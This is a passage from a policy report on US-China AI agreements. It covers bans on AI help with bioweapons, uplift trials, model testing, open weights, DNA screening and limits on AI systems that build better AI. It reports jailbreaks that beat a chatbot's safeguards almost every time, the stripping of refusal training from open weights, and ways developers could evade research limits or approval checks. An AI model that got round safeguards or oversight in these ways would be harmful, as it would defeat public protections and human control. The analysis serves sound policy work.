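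The argument from shared danger is strongest for bioterrorism, which even dictatorships do not want. In January Amodei made bioterrorism an exception to his general doubts about international cooperation on AI. A government would still be somewhat tempted to enforce the ban laxly, because safeguards cost developers money and a strict rule would restrict the open-weight models that China promotes abroad. But other governments could discover lax enforcement by testing the models.

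G is set low in the bioweapons example because most governments would gain little from developing their own weapon from a pathogen that might infect their own people. Amodei warns, however, that advances in biology could one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries. A weapon that spared the attacker's population would raise G, and fear of terrorists would not lower it.

With uncontrolled AI, cheating endangers the cheater too. Suppose a government thinks that secretly pursuing RSI has a probability q of ending in a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 100. Undetected cheating is then worth 10 − 100q instead of 10. If the government puts q at 1 percent, the detection threshold falls only from 0.67 to 0.64. At 5 percent, it falls to 0.5. At 10 percent, even undetected cheating is worth nothing, so the agreement can hold without monitoring.

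So much depends on what each government believes about q. Smith thinks China still has to become "properly scared". The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it can handle, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. A government with that fear has a strong reason to want American restraint but only a weak reason to restrain itself.

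The calculation also assumes that the other side is complying. A government that expects its rival to go ahead regardless faces much of the danger either way, and if it holds back, it mainly falls behind. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, reasoned this way on 8 September 2026 when he rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Even people who consider the danger extreme do not expect fear to make governments keep an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that AI could cause human extinction and propose a halt led by the United States and China, but they make verification a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

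Rivals can also limit weapons to protect their power or gain an advantage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. A ban on uplift could appeal to Washington and Beijing for the same reason, because it would keep a dangerous capability from smaller states and armed groups. But governments also negotiate limits to gain an edge over each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists this as one of three purposes, along with disarmament and stability. Beijing could reasonably suspect that motive if a proposed speed limit on RSI would leave it in second place.

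## Restricting AI help with biological weapons

Under a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, each government would promise to stop private users from getting AI help with these weapons and not to use AI in a bioweapons programme of its own. Amodei asked for both commitments in September. According to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, he wanted to ban the use of AI to produce biological weapons and to ban companies from letting their users do so.

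Every government gains from the promise about private users, because a terrorist can attack any country, including the one whose model gave the advice. Outsiders can also test whether governments are keeping part of that promise.

Outsiders cannot test the promise about weapons programmes, because a government can run an unfiltered model on a closed network. Even someone who saw the scientists' questions to the model might not know their purpose. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make a vaccine. To learn more, outsiders would need spies or inspections of biological laboratories, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for.

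Companies sometimes notice a possible state programme using their services. Enikos reports that Anthropic's models had recently received requests about pathogens that seemed to come from foreign state laboratories. But a government with a good model of its own does not need to send such requests to an American company.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, including the United States and China, have already promised not to make these weapons by any means. An AI agreement could repeat that promise in a sentence and focus its tests on what help private users can get from AI.

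### How much help AI models give

The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

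Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

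AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In the AI group, 68.8 percent kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

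The result was weak partly because the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models quickly produced plausible but mistaken answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND later read the participants' transcripts and agreed, concluding that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, since developers can correct bad advice much faster than novices can learn to work in a laboratory.

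AI already helps novices a great deal with written biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI averaged 28 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models scored higher without the novices, at between 55 and 61 percent.

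Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the newer evidence comes mainly from developers' own tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

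In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the same verdict it had given on Claude Opus 5 in July. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its June CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

These are a company's judgments of its own products, and outsiders can check them only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on tests that need many hours of human work. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May. Some of the human tests are informative. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which people used the model to write plans for a catastrophic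 attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible in practice.

Anthropic's CB-1 verdicts are consistent with Hong's trial. The trial used older models and could easily have missed a real effect. Anthropic began adding protections in 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, a conclusion that requires much less evidence than showing the danger exists. Specialists still disagree about how serious the danger is. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that models like Claude had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told *The Irish Times* that he expected AI to cause, within a year, the kind of alarm about biology that Mythos caused about cyber attacks, and possibly a real incident.

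CB-1 matters most for the promise about private users, while CB-2 matters increasingly for the promise about weapons programmes. A government that already employs competent weapons scientists gains little from a model that can explain a known weapon. It might gain a lot from a model that replaces experts it cannot hire, and would then be more tempted to cheat.

### What developers could have to do

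An agreement could require developers, or a government institute, to test each model before release. Testing takes staff time and delays the release, and Adler points out that a company that tests carefully when the law doesn't require it may fall behind a less careful competitor. A shared rule would remove that disadvantage. But laboratory trials like Hong's are too slow to run before every release. Hong's took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended. Developers would have to rely mostly on written tests, which seem to overstate what a novice can do in the laboratory with a model's help. Some harmless models would fail, but that is tolerable if the only consequence is a stronger filter.

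There was little testing to build on in 2025. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked for trials with human participants at seven leading American and Chinese developers and found one, at Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some of them with a version of Claude without safeguards. Neither the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, nor OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had reported such a trial.

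Once a model is in use, its developer can guard against its misuse in two main ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A filter is separate software that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Filters add to the developer's costs and also block legitimate researchers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet some users and give them fuller access. Vetting would become awkward under an international agreement, because an American company would have to decide whether to trust a Chinese government laboratory that studies vaccines.

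Neither protection is reliable. In Zhang's study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports similar complaints from experts who tested chatbots at AI companies' request. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot volunteered steps he hadn't thought to ask about and that the company's later fixes were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

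Chinese services have the same weakness. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports that three kinds of attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run through DeepSeek's own hosted service, got past the safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. None of the attacks required expertise in machine learning, and the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology while under attack. These results cannot be compared with the American complaints, because nobody ran the same attacks on both, but they suggest that no leading developer could honestly promise that its models will never help with biological weapons. A workable rule would require developers to keep the share of dangerous requests that succeed below an agreed level.

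Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that there is less dangerous knowledge to protect. They must do this before training, when they cannot be sure what the model would have learned from the material, and leaving it out may make the model worse at ordinary biology. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Claude Opus 5's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. A user can still fill the gaps by giving the model the missing papers to read, and anyone with the weights can train it on them.

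### How each government could test the other's models

An American agency could test a Chinese company's filter by opening accounts and asking dangerous questions, but it would have good reasons to keep those questions secret. A list of them with correct answers would help an attacker and might reveal what American weapons experts know. A developer that had seen the list could also train its model to refuse only those questions. A related problem arose with published tests in Zhang's study, where some participants found questions from two of them posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using one of the tests early.

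The two governments could instead keep separate sets of questions, test each other's models, and share only the results. Each would have to trust the other's account of what it had asked. To limit false accusations, each side could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its questions in advance, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the questions. In a dispute, a government could show a few of its questions to a small group of security-cleared experts from both countries. A shared set of harmless questions of similar difficulty would help both sides agree on what the scores mean.

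Quite short tests can expose a bad filter. If a filter lets through a fraction f of dangerous requests, the chance that n independent questions expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1 percent of dangerous questions, testers who ask 20 have an 18 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, slightly above the 17 percent that deterred cheating in the earlier bioweapons example. With 300 questions, the chance is 95 percent. But one dangerous answer does not prove a violation if the agreement allows a small failure rate. If it permits a rate of 1 percent and forbids 3 percent, testers would expect about three failures in 300 questions at the permitted rate and nine at the forbidden one. Random variation could make the two rates hard to tell apart, so testers would need to repeat the test.

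A company could also recognise the testers and give them a stricter filter than everyone else, so testers would need to use ordinary accounts, and the agreement would have to stop companies from banning them for their test questions. Auditors with access to a company's systems could check that all customers get the same filter. These auditors would also see private conversations and trade secrets, so each country would probably appoint its own and share only their findings with the other.

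Western governments already test Chinese models without a treaty. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the capabilities and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two agencies assessed Kimi K3 after its release on 16 July 2026 and before Moonshot published its weights, which it had scheduled for no later than 27 July. They tested only cyber capabilities, but they could have used the same eleven days for a first test in biology.

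China would gain more than the United States from a right to test. American frontier models are mostly closed, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. Without an agreement, Chinese testers can check American models less thoroughly than American testers can check Chinese ones.

Both governments would have to agree on which version of a model to test. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is the right way to compare what models can do, but it does not measure what the public can get from them. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service with a filter and on another company's servers without one. The model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first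 test and off in the second, so any difference in the results cannot be attributed to the filter alone. A joint testing procedure should change only one condition at a time.

### The dispute over open weights

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the control over access that filtering, monitoring and banning users depend on. Refusal training stays in the published model, but people with the weights can often undo it easily by training the model further. Testers therefore have to remove the model's safeguards to find out what it could do for an attacker. AISI says safeguards hardly hindered its own evaluations of recent open-weight models.

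The main reason for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can recall them once they are released. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can at least add a filter the same day. An open-weight model released in one country can also be used in others. Adler recalls that Anthropic tested a DeepSeek model in early 2025 and called it the most worrying it had seen. The model had few guardrails against sensitive bioweapons questions, according to Anthropic, although it was not yet very capable in that area. Adler notes that Anthropic, a competitor, had an incentive to say so. He proposes "mutual containment", in which each side restrains its own developers because it cannot control the other's.

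Opponents of restrictions can point to Hong's trial, in which unfiltered models gave novices at most modest help. They can also argue that restrictions would hurt legitimate users. Hospitals and universities use open models to work on private data without sending it to a company, and safety researchers need weights to study how models work. Smaller countries would become more dependent on a few American and Chinese companies. A restriction that only one country adopted would mostly send users to another country's models.

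China has further reasons to resist limits on open-weight models. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server can run these models on their own hardware. Those customers also supply the chips, which helps Chinese companies that cannot buy enough of them. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a seemingly neutral rule would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones. Beijing could fairly ask why it should give up its best means of competing while the United States keeps its chip controls.

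A ban on all open weights is therefore unlikely, and the evidence does not justify one. A more acceptable rule would let a developer publish any model that stays below an agreed danger level after testers have tried to strip out its safeguards. Licence terms, such as those in the custom licence Moonshot used for Kimi K3, are no substitute for that test because they will not deter someone planning a mass murder.

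The two sides would bargain mostly over the level at which the rule applies. At CB-1, it might already cover leading Chinese models, since Kimi K2.5 is about as capable in general as Claude Opus 4, the model that first worried Anthropic. At CB-2, it would probably cover no models yet and barely restrict China, but developers could keep publishing models that help people make known weapons. China is much more likely to accept CB-2, which would be a reasonable place to start provided both sides agreed to lower the level if a laboratory trial with newer models found substantial uplift.

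Governments may not have much time to agree on a limit, and agreement would be far easier before a company has a model that exceeds it. In June 2026, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached the CB-2 threshold. If open models trail in biology by four to eight months, as they do in other areas, one of similar strength could appear by February 2027, though this is only a rough estimate.

### Specialised biology models

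Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, biological design tools learn from genetic sequences or protein structures, and they can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. Endy thinks these tools could change the risk more than today's chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which such tools helped write complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that attack bacteria. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who works on these tools, told the *New York Times* that newer versions could generate proteins to fight cancer but might also create new toxins.

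An agreement for frontier developers would miss many biological AI tools. A fairly small model can do useful design work if it trains on good biological data, so a threshold based on compute would not cover it. The developers of these tools are often academics, who normally publish their code and models. In one survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards. Governments could make research funding conditional on a review before release and restrict access to the few datasets that matter most for dangerous designs. Researchers would lose time and some of the openness that lets them check each other's work. These measures would also fail to stop anyone who trained a tool on data that is already public.

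Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND argues that no single safeguard will be enough, and recommends screening precursors and detecting misuse as well as restricting access.

### Screening DNA orders

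A design for a pathogen cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Many laboratories do this by sending a sequence to a company that makes DNA to order. The company can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open model or a textbook, so it is the best protection against models that nobody can withdraw after release.

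Screening might not require a new treaty. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already cover synthetic DNA and oblige states to control it. On this reading, Washington and Beijing would only have to agree on how to carry out an existing duty. Many governments have no such controls, so they may interpret the convention and the resolution differently.

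American policy on DNA screening has been unsteady. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes it as a series of reactions by government and industry. The April 2024 framework required laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy only from DNA companies that screened orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. It did not bind every DNA company. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left companies unsure what standard applied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

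The technical standard was also due to change on 13 October 2026, when American companies were to start screening sequences for what they do. Older screening looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can design proteins that work like a dangerous one without looking much like it. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* recounts how researchers led by Microsoft showed that such designs could get past the companies' screening software. Judging function is much harder than matching a list, however, and false alarms would delay legitimate orders. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance. *Science* has since reported new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise", according to Homeland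 Security Newswire's summary.

Congress could go further by passing a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, which would have the Commerce Department require companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The rule would apply to every company that sells to American customers and would be enforced through audits and deliberate attempts to fool the screening, according to the AEI article. It would cover Chinese exporters, so the United States could regulate part of China's industry without Beijing's agreement. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter described in GEN's *Open Letter*. The Scientist's opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that without audits and penalties, even a binding rule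 would be voluntary in practice.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases, and it bars individuals from buying them. This is strict for listed items, but it is different from requiring companies to check every sequence that customers order. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) names the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and Britain as places where order screening has become central to biosecurity policy. Many companies elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen, so a customer refused by one company may find another that does not screen orders.

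The United States and China could therefore agree that their companies will screen to the same standard, and that each government may place decoy orders with the other's companies to check that they do. Decoy orders are among the least intrusive checks available because they reveal almost nothing about a country's weapons or AI. Both countries would also have to cover benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. According to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, the 2024 American framework covers the makers of these machines, but California's law does not explicitly mention them. These measures would not stop a government from making DNA for its own weapons programme, since it can build or buy the machines and exempt its laboratories from the rules.

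## Limiting AI systems that build better AI

A limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would restrict how developers do their own research, which outsiders cannot check by questioning a finished model. The two governments would have to specify the step in that research, or the speed of the research, at which the limit applies.

### How the loop works

Suppose researchers suspect that a different mix of training data would make their model better at mathematics. Someone has to design an experiment, write the code, train small models on several mixes and interpret the results. If one mix helps, someone decides to use it to train the next model.

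AI systems can take over these jobs one at a time. At first they mostly wrote code. Now they also run experiments, fix the ones that fail and sometimes suggest what to try. The process becomes fully automated when a model does every job, including deciding to train its successor, and the successor then repeats the process without human input.

When AI helps build better AI, the work still done by people determines much of the speed of the process. Suppose, for illustration, that AI works ten times as fast as people and that the steps happen one after another. If people still do 20 percent of the work at the old pace, the whole process takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs 3.6 times as fast. If they do 5 percent, it runs 6.9 times as fast, and if they do none, ten times. Removing the last 5 percent of human work therefore adds about as much speed as removing the 15 percent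 before it. A rule that required even one slow human step could prevent much of the speedup.

### How far the loop has closed

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a rival government would have little reason to accept them.

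OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, announced an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. But they did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully.

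The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

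Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. As the arithmetic above shows, work that has not sped up limits the overall gain.

METR's own figure also depends on which models are included and how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic had calculated 1.7 without the newest unreleased models. In August the Institute for Progress (IFP) noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. A government that could test only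 a rival's public models might therefore notice an acceleration late. METR's study covers one American company, and nobody seems to have published anything similar about a Chinese one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even in public models. Forecasts of when AI will automate this research differ by several years. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast cited by IFP projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

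### Candidate rules

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not specify those tools, and several quite different rules would fit the request.

| Rule | What someone has to measure | Who would measure it | How a developer could get round it |
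|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | FLOP used to train a model | Inspectors who track chips | Use better algorithms, or split the work into smaller runs |
| Cap on compute for automated research | Computing time of AI agents and the experiments they start | The developer, from its own logs | Record the agents' experiments as a person's work |
| Human approval before a model trains its successor | A dated decision by a named person | The developer, with outsiders checking its records | Approve every request on the basis of an AI-written summary |
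| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | When training ended and when research use began | The developer, with outsiders checking its records | Call the new model a minor update |
| Trigger at twofold acceleration | Growth in test scores compared with an earlier period | The developer or an outside evaluator | Choose favourable tests, or leave some models out |
| Ban on certain research | Topics and methods that researchers work on | Inspectors and intelligence services | Give the research another name |

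A cap on training compute is the easiest of these to check, because large training runs need thousands of chips. But it limits the size of the next model whether people or AI systems design it. AI systems doing research could still look for algorithms that get more out of the permitted compute, so successful recursive self-improvement would weaken the cap faster than ordinary research does.

A cap on compute for automated research would directly target the process of AI building better AI, but the same chips can do many other jobs. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after seeing signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The amount for its other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures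 imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction served its purpose of reducing work on Astra, but it would have done almost nothing to slow AI research in general.

Requiring human approval would change little for developers at present. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. The rule would therefore not have slowed the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, where people also remain in control, but it would prohibit the final step to a closed loop. The United States and China have already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, so the idea would be familiar to both. Approval can easily become a formality, though, for example when a manager has ten minutes to decide and relies on a summary written by the model under review.

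A waiting period sets the delay directly. Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei says the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer must wait W days before using each new model to build the next, it can produce at most 365/W generations a year, however fast the models work. That is 26 generations with a wait of 14 days, six with 60 and four with 90.

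These limits are close to current practice. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. At that pace, a two-week wait would be a small nuisance, but a 90-day wait would force a real change in schedule. However, the wait limits only the number of generations, not how much each one improves. Older models can continue doing research during the wait, and a developer could use more compute on each generation to make up for having fewer.

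Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. This is some evidence that a leading developer can wait a few weeks, though Anthropic chose the timing itself and can change its mind.

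### Why a twofold trigger would cause disputes

A trigger is attractive because nobody would have to slow down until AI was demonstrably speeding up research. But it would be hard to tell when that had happened. METR's figures, from eleven weeks inside the company, do not settle whether AI had doubled the pace of research. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone sped research up to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times that rate, which is below a twofold trigger. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.44, which is well above it.

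Well-informed people also disagree about the evidence. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has now crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). Google DeepMind uses its own thresholds, and the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists those for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Governments would first have to replace these private definitions with a common one.

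They would then have to agree on a starting point. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Its index may also overstate progress on messier work, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. A government that wanted to avoid the trigger could make either argument in good faith.

Self-reporting would not solve this. METR judged that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration taking place, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He also says that developers have not given their embedded evaluators the same access as employees, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

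The same concern limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company that keeps what is driving its research from the American public is very unlikely to show it to Chinese officials.

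Two bills introduced in Congress in mid-2026 would at least give the American government more information. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI development, though someone would still have to decide what counts as material.

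### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the permitted amount, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times.

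Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could still break the ban, but it would be slow. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them running at full speed need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also restricts research, because this margin would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall to a ninth in two years, and the 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days. A single advance can also reduce the necessary compute sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated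 rate. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. That argument weakens as AI takes over the research, since a secret project would then need fewer people who might talk.

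The November 2025 draft was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, and its limits apply mainly to training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must also control how people run it, which would require more invasive measures. Existing models do not yet automate all of this work, but METR's findings suggest that they already speed it up considerably. Governments that adopted the draft now might have to add those measures, which would mean asking for access to ordinary commercial computing.

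### Thresholds that redirect resources

The Institute for Progress (IFP) starts from the July letter but is more cautious. The letter claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim. For example, in one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. IFP considers the other two claims plausible but harder to test.

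IFP thinks the main danger is a quick succession of leaps like the one Claude Mythos made in cyber capabilities, with too little time between them to prepare defences. Developers might also lose control of models that improved faster than the systems meant to monitor them. A company might gain a great deal of power from internal models far ahead of anything available to the public.

IFP would have experts identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move staff and computing power to other work. It could spread existing AI more widely, for example by serving more customers or building new applications, or do research that made further automation safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP has not proposed numbers for the thresholds. It wants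 CAISI to write guidelines on rapid capability growth, and it wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that companies can move computing power quickly when they have to, and that they will move it to whatever is most useful to them. The list of acceptable uses therefore matters a great deal. A better coding assistant is a commercial application, but the developer's own researchers will use it too. Similarly, safety research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also makes it a better research assistant.

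China would probably object as well, because IFP combines the thresholds with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

### Whether a limit on RSI can be narrow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is too broad to be narrow in this report's sense. It would halt progress in general AI, potentially for decades, and that progress is most of what the two countries are competing over. Scher and colleagues do describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted. The draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

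IFP's proposal is narrow because it restricts only some activities and allows rapid progress in the rest, but the activities are hard to separate in practice. The same engineer may use the same coding agent, on the same chips, to fix a customer's software and then a training run. An evaluator would have to see nearly all of a developer's work to know whether the developer had crossed a threshold.

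Human approval combined with a waiting period comes closest to a narrow limit. It applies only when a new model starts work on its successor, and does not restrict products, chips or older models. Like any limit on recursive self-improvement, it would still slow AI progress overall. Satellites also could not detect when a model starts this work, because it happens inside a company.

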